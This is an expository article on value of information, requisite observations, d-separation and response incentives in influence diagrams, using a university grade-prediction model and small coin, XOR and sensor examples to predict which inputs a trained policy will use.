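# Value of information and requisite observations as predictors of what a trained policy uses

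## Decisions, observations and the value of information

In decision theory, the value of information measures how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns the value of some variable before it acts. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, introduced it in 1966 with the example of a construction company that is bidding for a contract and must decide how much to pay to learn the lowest competing bid. Analysts later combined the idea with influence diagrams, whose arrows show how the variables in a decision problem affect one another and what the decision-maker can observe. A rule for reading the arrows, called d-separation, identifies observations that are useless whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. The remaining observations are called *requisite*.

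For decades, people used these methods to advise other people on decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead used the diagrams to understand and predict the behaviour of machine learning systems that developers train towards an objective. This raises the question of whether a diagram of a task can show in advance which inputs a trained system will depend on. If so, a university could find out, before training an admissions model, whether the model would have any incentive to treat applicants differently by gender.

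Three questions about an observation are easily confused. The first is whether it could be needed, which depends on the graph. The second is whether it is worth anything, which depends on the probabilities and payoffs of the particular problem. The third is whether a trained policy uses it, which depends on that policy. The value of information concerns the second question, and the other two are hard to state clearly without it.

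### Policies and influence diagrams

An observation is a variable whose value is available to the agent when it makes a given decision. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, or to a probability for each action if the policy is random. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

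Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce a policy. The algorithm lets a system act in an environment, records a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions with high reward become more frequent. This tends to increase expected reward, but there is no general guarantee that the resulting policy is optimal. Supervised learning fits the same scheme if one treats the prediction as the decision and its accuracy as the utility.

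An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance nodes stand for uncertain facts, decision nodes for choices and utility nodes for payoffs. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013) draws them as ovals, rectangles and diamonds respectively. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the probabilities at that node may depend on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value at the tail when it chooses.

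The drawing contains no numbers. A fully specified problem adds a probability distribution for every chance and utility node, conditional on the nodes that point to it. It leaves out the decision node's distribution, which a policy supplies.

The running example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses a model to predict the grades of new students. The chance nodes are race, gender, high school, education and grade. Race affects which high school a student attended, high school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender, in this hypothetical cohort, affects none of these. The decision is the predicted grade, with information links from gender and from high school. The utility is accuracy, with arrows from the true grade and from the prediction. The main chain therefore runs

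race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

with two further arrows, high school → predicted grade and gender → predicted grade. The model has no direct access to race, though it does see the high school, which carries some trace of it. The university would like accurate predictions from a model that does not treat students differently by race or gender.

### The value of a single observation

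To find what an observation X is worth to a decision D, solve the problem twice. First put in the information link X → D and find the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. Then take the link out and find the highest expected utility again. The value of information is the difference, which van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, write in essentially this form:

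VoI(X) = max over policies of E[U], with X → D present, minus max over policies of E[U], with X → D absent.

Here U is the sum of all utility nodes. An observation is *material* if this difference is strictly positive. The term comes from *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 2016), where materiality concerns whether observing a variable before a decision affects the choice and thereby improves it.

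The two maximisations are separate, so the agent can adopt a different policy in each case. Nothing else changes because, as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains, the model specifies probabilities only for the nodes that are not decisions, and these probabilities are the same with or without the link from X to D. X must not be downstream of D, since the link would then create a cycle.

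The simplest case is a coin flip, and van Merwijk and colleagues use an equivalent example. A fair coin X lands 0 or 1, the agent guesses D = 0 or D = 1, and the utility is 1 if the guess matches the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin can match it and get a utility of 1, while an agent that doesn't see it has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever it guesses. The value of observing the coin is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

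Suppose the grade predictor gets a reward of 1 for correctly forecasting whether a student passes and 0 otherwise. Half the students come from high school A, where 80% pass, and half from high school B, where 30% pass. If the predictor can't observe the school, the best policy forecasts a pass for everyone, and its expected reward is the overall pass rate, 0.55. If it can, the best policy forecasts a pass for students from A and a fail for students from B, and its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. The value of information for high school is the difference, 0.20.

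If the pass rates are instead 90% and 60%, a predictor without the school forecasts a pass for everyone and is right 75% of the time. A predictor with the school makes the same forecasts, because a pass is the more likely result at both schools, so it is also right 75% of the time. High school is now worth nothing because knowing it never changes the forecast. The graph is the same as before, and the school still shifts the chance of a pass by thirty percentage points, as much as some very valuable observations do.

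The difference can be zero but never negative. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, give the short proof for one decision and one uncertain variable. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x and u(a, x) the utility of action a in that outcome. An agent that sees x picks the best action for each outcome separately, while an agent that does not must settle on one action for all of them:

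Σ p(x) max over a of u(a, x) ≥ max over a of Σ p(x) u(a, x).

The left side is at least as large because the agent on the left could always ignore the extra information and choose the single action that is best on the right.

That argument assumes that the agent re-optimises and that nobody else reacts. Everitt, Fox and colleagues make both assumptions explicit in a post on the Alignment Forum. In their example, Mr Jones must decide whether to water his lawn. The value of a weather forecast to him is the difference between how he fares with it and without it, and the comparison only makes sense if he adapts his watering to what he knows in each case. They also note that extra information can lower expected utility when several agents interact. For example, an adversary who knows that the agent is better informed may play more cautiously. The results below concern a single agent.

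Another common measure of the value of information is its buying price, the highest price that Howard's contracting company should pay. Poh and Horvitz define it as the payment at which the decision-maker is indifferent between buying the information and going without. They point out that it generally differs from the gain in expected utility unless the decision-maker is risk-neutral. The two measures can even rank sources of information differently. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two departments of one organisation that face different gambles and share the same risk-averse utility function. Over a range of risk tolerances, the gain in expected utility is higher in one department and the buying price is higher in the other. For a system trained on expected reward, the reward serves as utility and there is usually no seller to pay, so the gain in expected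 utility is the relevant measure.

### Two observations together

An agent usually has more than one observation. The definition still applies, because adding or removing the link from X leaves the other links unchanged. Let V(S) be the best attainable expected utility when the agent observes the set of variables S. The value of X to an agent that already observes S is then V(S together with X) − V(S).

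In the grade example, the value of observing race depends on the choice of S. Suppose the pass rates are still 80% at school A and 30% at the other school, and that 70% of one racial group attended A, against 30% of a second group of equal size. The probability of passing is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 in the first group and 0.45 in the second. A predictor that observes race but not school forecasts a pass for the first group and a fail for the second, and is right 60% of the time, compared with 55% for a predictor that observes neither. Race is therefore worth 0.05. If the predictor already observes school, race is worth nothing, because in this graph race affects the grade only through school. Gender is worth nothing whether or not the predictor observes school.

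Everitt and colleagues draw the same contrast from the graph without numbers. Race has no value of information while the model has access to high school, but it can gain value if the designers remove high school. They might well do so to stop race from influencing the predictions. Removing high school does cut that influence, but a predictor that somehow regained a signal of race would then have a use for it. Poh and Horvitz prove more generally that if Y gives the agent no further information about the utility once X is known, then X is worth at least as much as Y. The numbers above agree with this ordering, since high school is worth 0.20 on its own and race 0.05.

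Three small problems show the main ways two observations can interact. In each, the target is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. The entries are the highest expected utilities the agent can attain, except in the last column.

| Problem | Neither observed | First only | Second only | Both | Value of the second, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
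| Two perfect copies of the target | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target is the XOR of two fair bits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independent sensors, accuracy 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

**Copies.** Suppose two displays both show how the coin landed. An agent with either display already earns 1, so each is worth 0 given the other, but the pair is worth 0.5. An engineer who calculated that each display was worth 0 and deleted both would halve the expected utility. Immaterial observations can safely be removed one at a time if the values of the rest are recalculated after each removal, but in general they can't safely be removed together.

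An input is rarely a perfect copy of another, but it is often derived from one. Everitt and colleagues in the 2019 paper describe a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and a noisy estimate of walking distance that another program computed from the step count alone. The estimate would be useful on its own, but it has no value to a system with the step count, which already contains everything the estimate could reveal about activity. Unlike with the two displays, the reverse may well not hold, because the estimate is noisy and the step count could still add information to it.

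Physical activity is also valuable in this example, even though the system doesn't observe it. One can add a link from activity to the recommendation and compute the difference as usual, which gives the amount a system with direct access would gain. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a positive value for an unobserved variable is a hint that the agent may try to infer the variable from what it does observe, as the recommender infers activity from steps.

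The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Let the target be the XOR of two independent fair bits. An agent that sees only the first bit learns nothing about the target, because the second bit is equally likely to make it 0 or 1. It earns 0.5 on average, the same as an agent that sees nothing. An agent that sees both bits can compute the target and earns 1. Each bit is therefore worth 0 alone and 0.5 once the agent has the other. The pair is also worth 0.5, so adding the values each bit has when the other is available would give 1, twice the true total.

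Each bit in this problem, taken alone, gives no information about the target. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses the same pattern as a counterexample, in which seeing either variable alone leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the target and seeing both leaves none. To show that an observation could have positive value in some problem with a given graph, Van Merwijk and colleagues build a problem in which the agent must combine that observation with others by XOR to recover the answer, so the others are insufficient without it.

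Economists and computer scientists call observations like the two displays *substitutes* and observations like the two bits *complements*. Which label applies depends on the decision. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) illustrates this with two signals, each with two parts. The first part of either signal is enough to determine one component of an event, but determining another component requires the second parts of both signals. The signals are substitutes if correctly predicting the first component pays slightly more, and complements if correctly predicting the second does.

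**Sensors.** Two instruments report on the target. The first is right with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent given the target. Bayes' rule gives the following for each pair of readings.

| First sensor | Second sensor | Probability of the pair | Chance that the target is 1 | Best call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 1 |
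| 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0 |

The second sensor carries information about the target. When the first sensor reads 1, the probability that the target is 1 is 0.80, and the second sensor moves it up to 0.90 or down to 0.63, but never across 0.5. A reading from the first sensor gives odds of 4 to 1 in its favour and a reading from the second gives only 7 to 3, so when they disagree the odds still favour the first by 12 to 7. The best decision therefore follows the first sensor in every row and earns 0.8, the same as an agent with only the first sensor would earn. The second sensor adds no value when the first is available, although it would be worth 0.2 on its own.

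A third sensor, also with accuracy 0.7 and independent errors, is likewise worth nothing to an agent that has only the first. With all three sensors, however, the best policy is a majority vote, because when both weaker sensors contradict the strong one, their combined odds of 49 to 9 outweigh its 4 to 1. The vote is right with probability 0.826, so the third sensor is worth 0.026 to an agent that already has the first two. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that value of information does not obey diminishing returns, even in models as simple as several independent reports on one hidden variable, because an agent may need several observations before it has reason to change its action. They study how to choose observations. Greedy selection, which keeps adding whichever observation helps most, reaches at least about 63% of the best possible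 total when returns do diminish, but that guarantee does not carry over to value of information. In the XOR problem, greedy selection would stop before choosing any bit, because no bit improves the decision on its own.

Whether the second sensor is worthless also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose the agent can also decline to call, for a certain utility of 0.75. With the first sensor alone, it still calls every time and gets an expected utility of 0.8. With both, it calls when they agree and declines when they disagree, for an expected utility of 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.75 = 0.845, so the second sensor is now worth 0.045 instead of 0. Suppose instead that the agent reports a probability and is penalised by the squared distance between the report and the target. The best report is then the agent's actual probability, so any observation that changes the probability has value. The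 second sensor cuts the expected penalty from 0.160 to about 0.143. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) also measures value by squared error, and under that measure each of the two XOR bits is still worth 0 alone, while the two together are worth 1/4. Tasks with a few discrete actions leave much more room for observations that are informative but have no value to the agent.

### A ceiling on utility

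Both terms in the definition are maxima over policies, so the value of information is how much an observation can raise the maximum expected utility for an agent with a particular set of other observations. It does not refer to any policy that an agent actually follows. Two facts about optimal policies show how much it implies about whether a policy uses the observation.

If an observation is material, every optimal policy depends on it. An optimal policy that did not would still be available after the link was removed and would perform equally well, so the ceiling would not drop and the observation would have no value. If an observation's value is zero, some optimal policy does without it, but others may depend on it. In the sensor problem with two calls, one action is strictly better in every row of the table, so the only optimal policy ignores the second sensor. In the problem with two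 displays, a policy that copies the second display without using the first is also optimal, even though the second display has zero value.

A trained policy may not be optimal, and a policy that is not optimal can use an observation without benefiting from it, or ignore one that is valuable. An agent that sees the coin and always calls the opposite earns 0, though its behaviour depends on the coin as completely as that of an agent that always calls it correctly. An agent that calls 1 every time earns 0.5 and does not depend on the coin at all. All three face the same decision problem, in which the coin is worth 0.5. In the XOR problem, a policy that ignores the first bit earns 0.5 however it responds to the second, so its return does not show whether it uses the second bit. With the two displays, one training run could end in a policy that reads only the first display and another in a policy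 that reads only the second. Both would earn 1 every time until one of the displays broke, so until then their returns would not show which display each policy reads.

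## The graphical test for a single decision

Before training a system, a designer often knows which variables affect which others but not the probabilities or payoffs. This is sometimes enough to show that an observation has no value. In the grade example, gender has no value whatever the pass rates are, but the value of high school depends on them and can't be determined from the graph alone. A test based on d-separation distinguishes these two kinds of observation.

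### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. In a graph, information can travel between two variables along any path that joins them, even against the arrows. Whether it gets past a node depends on how the path's arrows meet there and on which variables are already known.

In a chain, the arrows run through the middle node in one direction, as in high school → education → grade. The school gives information about the grade because it affects the student's education. Knowing the middle node, here the quality of that education, blocks the path, so the school then gives no further information about the grade.

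In a fork, arrows run from the middle node to both sides. The fitness tracker example contains the fork step count ← physical activity → fitness. A high step count suggests an active user, and an active user is likely to be fit. Once we know the user's physical activity, the step count gives no further information about fitness, so knowing the middle node blocks a fork too.

In a collider, two arrows point into the middle node. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes a contest in which two coin flips determine whether someone wins a prize (coin 1 → prize ← coin 2). The flips are independent, so seeing one coin gives no information about the other. Suppose the contestant wins if the coins match. Then someone who knows the contestant won and sees that the first coin landed heads can conclude that the second did too. A collider therefore blocks a path when nothing is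 known and opens it when the middle node is known.

Knowing a consequence of the middle node also opens a collider. In an example that Everitt and colleagues take from Judea Pearl, either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. A homeowner who receives the call has reason to suspect a burglar, but less reason after learning there was an earthquake. The two causes are independent at first, but knowing about the call makes them dependent, even though the homeowner never hears the alarm.

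The definition of d-separation combines these cases. Let Z be the set of known variables, and call a node a descendant of another if one can reach it by following arrows forward. Z blocks a path if the path contains at least one of the following:

- a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z;
- a collider such that neither its middle node nor any descendant of that node is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Otherwise, X and Y are d-connected given Z.

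Two theorems connect this rule with probability. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1988 that if Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. This property is called soundness. Dan Geiger and Pearl proved in 1990 that if two variables are d-connected given Z, they are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph, but not necessarily in all of them. This is called completeness. In Shachter's contest, for example, an arrow runs from the first coin to the prize, but if both coins are fair and the prize is for a match, seeing the first coin alone leaves the chance of winning at one half. Seeing it would change the chance if the coins were biased or if the prize were for two heads.

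### Stating and running the test

Let D be the decision and let U_D be the utility nodes that are descendants of D, which are the only ones the decision can affect. An observation X is nonrequisite if D and the agent's other observations d-separate X from U_D:

X ⊥ U_D | {D} ∪ (all observations of D except X).

Otherwise X is requisite. The condition includes the other observations because X is useful only if it provides information that they don't. The test leaves out utilities that D cannot affect, since they contribute the same amount whatever the agent does.

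The decision appears in the condition because the agent compares actions and needs to know, for each one, whether X is still informative about the utility once it has taken that action. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a recruiter who wants candidates to be hired and who can observe their gender. If gender affects hiring only through the recruiter's choice, the graph is the chain gender → recruited → hired. The choice blocks this chain, so the recruiter doesn't need to observe gender. If gender also affects hiring directly, nothing blocks the second path, gender → hired, so gender is requisite.

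In the grade example, the only utility is accuracy, which is a descendant of the predicted grade. Testing gender means treating the predicted grade and high school as known. Two paths connect gender to accuracy.

- **gender → predicted grade → accuracy.** The predicted grade is the middle of a chain and is known, so it blocks the path.
- **gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy.** The predicted grade is a collider here, and knowing it lets information through. High school is the middle of a fork and is known, so it blocks the path.

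Both paths are blocked, so gender is nonrequisite. The test for high school treats the predicted grade and gender as known. The path high school → education → grade → accuracy is a series of chains, and neither education nor grade is known, so the path is open. One open path is enough to make high school requisite. The minimal reduction of the graph therefore removes the link from gender and keeps the link from high school.

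The same test applies to a variable that the agent does not observe, if one first adds a link from it to the decision. The test for race treats the predicted grade, high school and gender as known. Race affects education only through high school, which blocks that path, so race is nonrequisite. Education would be requisite, because the path education → grade → accuracy is open. The added link cannot create an open path to the utility, because any path that starts with it reaches the decision and then either continues to the decision's effects, in which case the decision blocks it, or goes back through another observation, which blocks it.

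Whether an observation is requisite depends on the objective as well as the inputs. A 1975 analysis of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley found that men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both observe an applicant's choice of department but not the applicant's gender. The first wants strong students and the right number in each department, while the second wants strong students and a student body biased towards one gender. Gender affects the first university's objective only through the choice of department, and observing that choice blocks the path. Gender affects the second university's objective directly, so it would be requisite if the university could observe it. The second university may therefore be using department to infer gender, even though it has the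 same inputs as the first.

Researchers first developed such tests to save computation. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998), in *A Note about Redundancy in Influence Diagrams*, proposed a d-separation criterion for redundant observations in diagrams with a single utility node. In 2001, Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson defined nonrequisite observations and gave the minimal reduction, along with a procedure for removing links when there are several decisions. Removing an observation can greatly reduce the number of possible policies. As Carey and colleagues note, an agent with two actions and one binary observation has four deterministic policies, but only two if it can ignore the observation. With ten binary observations there are 2^1024 such policies, and dropping one observation leaves 2^512.

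The test's result depends on exactly which variables are treated as known. *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013), which Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen first presented in 1999, proposes a similar criterion but treats all observations as known, including the one under test. Everitt and colleagues point out that the formal definition of d-separation also counts a path as blocked if one of its endpoints is known. Taken literally, Nielsen and Jensen's criterion would therefore rule out even high school.

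### The Bayes-ball algorithm

Listing every path in a large graph is impractical. Shachter's Bayes-ball algorithm avoids the listing by sending an imaginary ball from the utilities through the graph. The decision and its observations count as observed nodes, and the ball ignores the information links. The following rules determine where the ball goes from each node.

| Node reached | Ball arrives from a child | Ball arrives from a parent |
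|---|---|---|
| Unobserved chance node | Continues to all parents and all children | Continues to all children |
| Observed node | Stops | Returns to all parents |

A parent of the current node has an arrow into it, and a child has an arrow from it. In the top row, the ball passes through chains and forks whose middle node is unobserved. In the bottom row, the middle node is observed, so the ball stops at chains and forks but passes through colliders. If a collider is unobserved but has an observed descendant, the ball travels down to that descendant and back up, which reproduces the rule about the alarm and the telephone call.

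In the grade example, the ball starts at accuracy and moves to its two parents, the predicted grade and the true grade. It stops at the predicted grade. From the true grade it goes up to education, and then up to high school, where it stops because high school is observed. It also goes back down some of the same arrows but reaches no new nodes that way. It does not reach gender or race.

The observations that the ball reaches are the requisite ones. A single run tests every observation, because whether the ball reaches a node depends on the nodes along the way, not on whether that node is itself observed. Shachter also marks each node to stop the ball from crossing an arrow twice in the same direction, so the running time grows at most linearly with the size of the graph.

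The marks also show which probabilities the analyst might need. In this example, they are the probabilities for accuracy, grade and education, the nodes from which the ball went on to their parents. The analyst can find the best policy without estimating how race affects a student's choice of school. In *d-Separation* (2013), Geiger, Verma and Pearl describe the same benefit for an analyst who builds a network by interviewing an expert and can avoid asking for numbers that cannot affect the answer. They represent the probabilities at each node as an extra parent of that node, and ignore the extra parents that are d-separated from the quantity of interest. Because d-separation is complete, the analyst cannot discard any more of these extra parents without looking at the numbers.

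### Why a nonrequisite observation has no value

The test is sound if every nonrequisite observation has zero value in every problem with the same graph. The proof relies on the soundness of d-separation.

Suppose X is nonrequisite, and let o stand for the values of the agent's other observations. D and the other observations d-separate X from the utilities that D can affect. For any action d, and any two values x and x′ that can occur together with o, the expected utility is therefore the same:

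E[U_D | d, o, x] = E[U_D | d, o, x′].

This holds for every action, so an action that is best when X = x is also best when X = x′. For each o, let d*(o) be one such best action, which exists because the number of actions is finite. The policy that takes d*(o) whatever the value of X is optimal, because no other action has higher expected utility in any situation that can arise. The remaining utilities do not depend on D, so they cannot change the ranking. Because this policy never uses X, it is still available after the designer removes the link from X to D. The highest attainable expected utility therefore stays the same, and the value of information is zero.

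This argument covers removing only one observation. As the example of the two displays showed, removing several observations together can lower expected utility even when each is worthless on its own. With a single decision, nonrequisite observations do not have this problem, so the designer can remove them all at once. This follows from a property of d-separation that Everitt and colleagues use in their proof. If the utility is d-separated from X given Y and some other variables Z, and from Y given X and Z, then Z alone d-separates the utility from both X and Y.

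To see why, suppose that some path from the utility to X or Y were open given Z alone. Starting from the utility, the path first reaches one of the two, say X. Adding Y to the known variables cannot block this stretch, because it does not pass through Y. The utility would then be d-connected to X given Y and Z, which contradicts the assumption. Repeating the argument shows that D and the requisite observations d-separate all the nonrequisite observations from the utilities. The expected utility of each action then depends only on the requisite observations, so choosing the best action for each combination of their values gives an optimal policy for the minimal reduction.

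Both displays are requisite, so they are not a counterexample. Once one display is known, the other gives no information about the coin, but only because of the particular probabilities. In the graph, the coin points to both displays and to the utility, so the path display ← coin → utility stays open.

Everitt and colleagues' proof is slightly different. They start with an optimal policy and replace the nonrequisite observations with a fixed stand-in value, so that the policy no longer varies with the real ones. They use the same stand-in throughout, which needs a small correction. If the stand-in cannot occur together with the actual requisite observations, the policy may choose a bad action, because an optimal policy can take any action in a situation that never arises. The stand-in may therefore have to differ for different values of the requisite observations.

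### Why the graph cannot rule out more

The test is complete as well as sound, which makes it the best possible test for a single decision. Soundness alone would not make it useful, since a test that never dismissed any observation would also be sound. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness in their Theorem 9, which shows that for any requisite X, there are probabilities and payoffs that fit the graph and make X material. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim found the result independently in 2020, in work that also gives a criterion for several decisions.

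The completeness of d-separation is not enough to prove this. It guarantees a distribution in which the utility depends on a requisite X, but an observation can be related to the utility without helping the agent to choose. X might make the utility more variable without changing its average, or raise the expected utility of every action by the same amount. It might also change the difference in expected utility between two actions without changing which is better, as high school does when the pass rates are 90% and 60%. Everitt and colleagues point out that Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof of completeness showed only that the utility depends on X. They supply the missing step by constructing a decision problem in which the agent cannot do well without X.

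X is requisite, so it is d-connected to some utility node U that the decision D can affect. This gives the construction a directed path from D to U, called the control path, and an open path between X and U, called the information path. The problem contains a hidden random bit, and the agent earns 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. The control path carries the action to the utility, and the information path connects X to the hidden bit. All nodes outside the construction are constant, so they carry no information.

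If the information path has no colliders, it has a single source S, with arrows leading to X on one side and to U on the other. X may itself be the source. Suppose S is a fair coin flip and the other nodes on the path copy it. An agent that observes X can match S every time and earn 1. The agent's other observations don't reveal S, because an open path passes through them only at colliders, and this path has none. An agent without X therefore earns 0.5 on average, so X is worth 0.5. In the grade example, this is a cohort where half the students attend each school, everyone from A passes and everyone from B fails.

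When the path contains a collider, X may be useful even if it gives no information about the hidden bit on its own. The smallest example has the path X → O ← S → U, where the agent observes X and O and must guess S. Let X and S be independent fair bits, and let O be their XOR. O is then S encrypted with the key X, so the agent needs both X and O to recover S, as in the earlier XOR problem.

In general, the information path has m colliders and takes the form

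X ← S₀ → C₁ ← S₁ → C₂ ← … → Cₘ ← Sₘ → U,

where an arrow may stand for a longer directed path. The path is open, so each collider Cᵢ is either an observation or has a descendant that is an observation. Call that observation Oᵢ. The sources S₀ to Sₘ are independent fair bits, and X copies S₀. Each collider is the XOR of the two sources on either side of it, and Oᵢ copies the result. The agent earns 1 if its action matches Sₘ.

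An agent with all its observations takes the XOR of X and O₁ to Oₘ. Every source except Sₘ appears twice and cancels out, which leaves Sₘ, so the agent earns 1 every time. An agent without X knows only where neighbouring sources differ. The following table shows two equally likely cases with two colliders.

| S₀ | S₁ | S₂ | O₁ | O₂ | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

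The second row flips all the sources of the first. This leaves O₁ and O₂ unchanged but reverses S₂, the bit the agent has to match. Only X distinguishes the two cases. The same is true for every sequence of sources, so an agent without X is right half the time whatever it does, and X is again worth 0.5.

In an actual graph, these paths may cross. If the information path meets the control path before the utility, one compares the action with the hidden bit at the meeting point and passes the result on to U. If two colliders lead to the same observation, the 2019 version of the proof gives that observation two components, one for each collider. The 2021 version instead reroutes the information path through the point where the two branches meet. Each rerouting reduces the number of colliders, so the process ends after finitely many steps.

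### Requisite observations that have no value

Completeness guarantees that a requisite observation is material in at least one problem with the same graph, but not necessarily in the problem at hand.

In the example with two sensors, the target affects both readings and determines which call earns the reward. The path second sensor ← target → utility is open because the agent doesn't observe the target. The second sensor is therefore requisite, but if its accuracy is 0.7 and the first sensor's is 0.8, it is worth nothing to an agent that has the first. If the second sensor's accuracy were 0.9, the agent should follow it whenever the two disagree, and it would be worth 0.1. The graph is the same in both cases, so no test that uses only the graph can correctly determine in both whether the second sensor has value.

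The two displays have the same graph as the two sensors, and both are requisite even though each is worthless given the other. Marking each display in the graph as an exact function of the coin does not change this. Shachter's algorithm treats such a node as known once all its parents are known, so it can infer a display from the coin, but dismissing the second display requires inferring the coin from the first. Shachter mentions invertible relationships like this one as a possible extension.

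An observation can have zero value across a range of probabilities, even when the graph allows it to have value. In the sensor example, if the first sensor's accuracy is 0.8, the second is worth nothing at any accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8. Small changes to the numbers within this range affect how much information the second sensor carries, but don't give it value. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the graph can overestimate incentives. They cited Christopher Meek's theorem that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all distributions that fit a graph, and suggested that a similar result would likely hold for incentives. The sensor example is evidence against this when the agent has only a few actions.

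The test also depends on having the right graph, and missing arrows do more harm than unnecessary ones. If gender did affect grades directly, the path gender → grade → accuracy would be open, and dismissing gender would be a mistake. An unnecessary arrow can make the test retain a worthless observation but never dismiss a valuable one.

### Response incentives

A variable that the agent never observes can affect its decision through one that the agent does observe, so knowing which observations are requisite is not enough to tell which variables affect the decision. To cover this case, Everitt and colleagues define a response incentive. A policy responds to a variable if, in at least one case, changing that variable while holding the underlying sources of chance fixed would change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

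By their Theorem 12, some problem with a given graph has a response incentive on a variable if and only if the graph's minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to the decision. In the grade example, a response incentive is possible on race, because the minimal reduction contains the path race → high school → predicted grade, but not on gender, because the reduction lacks the link from gender.

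With pass rates of 80% at A and 30% at B, every optimal policy forecasts a pass for students from A and a fail for students from B. Suppose, as before, that 70% of one racial group and 30% of the other attend A. Changing race would then change the school, and therefore the forecast, for at least 40% of students. Every optimal policy responds to race, although none observes it and observing it would not improve the forecasts. With pass rates of 90% and 60%, forecasting a pass for everyone is optimal, and that policy does not respond to race. Like the test for value of information, this test identifies what is possible given the graph.

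One direction of the theorem follows from the soundness proof, which shows that some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations. If no directed path in the minimal reduction leads from a variable to the decision, changing the variable cannot change any of these observations, so this policy does not respond to it. The other direction adapts the hidden-bit problem, with the variable acting as a switch. In its normal position, the variable passes the bit to a requisite observation, and every optimal policy matches the bit each time. In its off position, the variable replaces that observation with a constant. The policy could then match the bit only half the time, so its action must change in some cases.

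Everitt and colleagues use response incentives to study counterfactual fairness. A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing the person's race or gender would have changed it. Both race and gender lead to the predicted grade in the original graph, so a policy could be unfair with respect to either. They prove that every optimal policy is unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. There can be a response incentive on race but not on gender. Removing the model's access to high school breaks the only path from race to the prediction, which rules out the response incentive, even though race can then gain value of information.

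A response incentive is sometimes desirable, as when designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button. If no directed path in the minimal reduction leads from the button to the system's decision, at least one optimal policy does not respond to the button.

To test for a response incentive, the designer must also know which variables cause which. For value of information, the arrows only have to represent the probabilities correctly. For example, reversing the arrow race → high school would leave the same distributions possible and would not change which observations are requisite. But it would remove the directed path from race to the predicted grade, so the test would wrongly rule out a response incentive on race.

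## Several decisions and limited memory

Systems trained by reinforcement learning usually make many decisions in a row, and an observation at one decision can matter because of what the agent does at another. A policy then has one rule for each decision. The single-decision test still applies to each information link, but one pass over the graph may not be enough.

### Removing links one at a time

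Suppose the university adds a program that receives an applicant's high school and decides whether to set a flag. The grade predictor receives both the flag and the high school, and the flag has no other use. The graph now has two decisions and three information links: high school → flag, high school → predicted grade, and flag → predicted grade.

The flag is nonrequisite for the predicted grade because its only paths to accuracy run through the predicted grade or back through high school, and both are known. High school, however, is requisite for the flag. The flag can affect accuracy through the predicted grade, and the path high school → education → grade → accuracy is open. A designer who tested every link once in the original graph would therefore keep high school → flag. But after the designer removes flag → predicted grade, the flag no longer affects any utility. Observing high school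 then cannot help the first program, so the designer can remove high school → flag too.

The minimal reduction is the graph left when no nonrequisite link remains. According to *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013; first presented in 2000), each graph has only one, whatever the order of removal. The order does affect the amount of work. For the graphs studied in the paper, a single sweep from the last decision back to the first is enough, and its running time is proportional to the number of decisions times the size of the graph. A sweep from first to last would test high school → flag too early and need a second round.

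The reduction does not change the best attainable expected utility, and any optimal policy for the reduced graph is also optimal for the original. In an example with four decisions, Nilsson and Lauritzen first remove the links into the fourth decision from the first and the third. The third decision then affects only one utility node, so the link from the first decision to the third also becomes nonrequisite. Their method reduces the largest group of variables that the computer must handle together to four, compared with six under a traditional method. If the variables are binary, that group has 16 combinations of values instead of 64.

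### Memory and solubility

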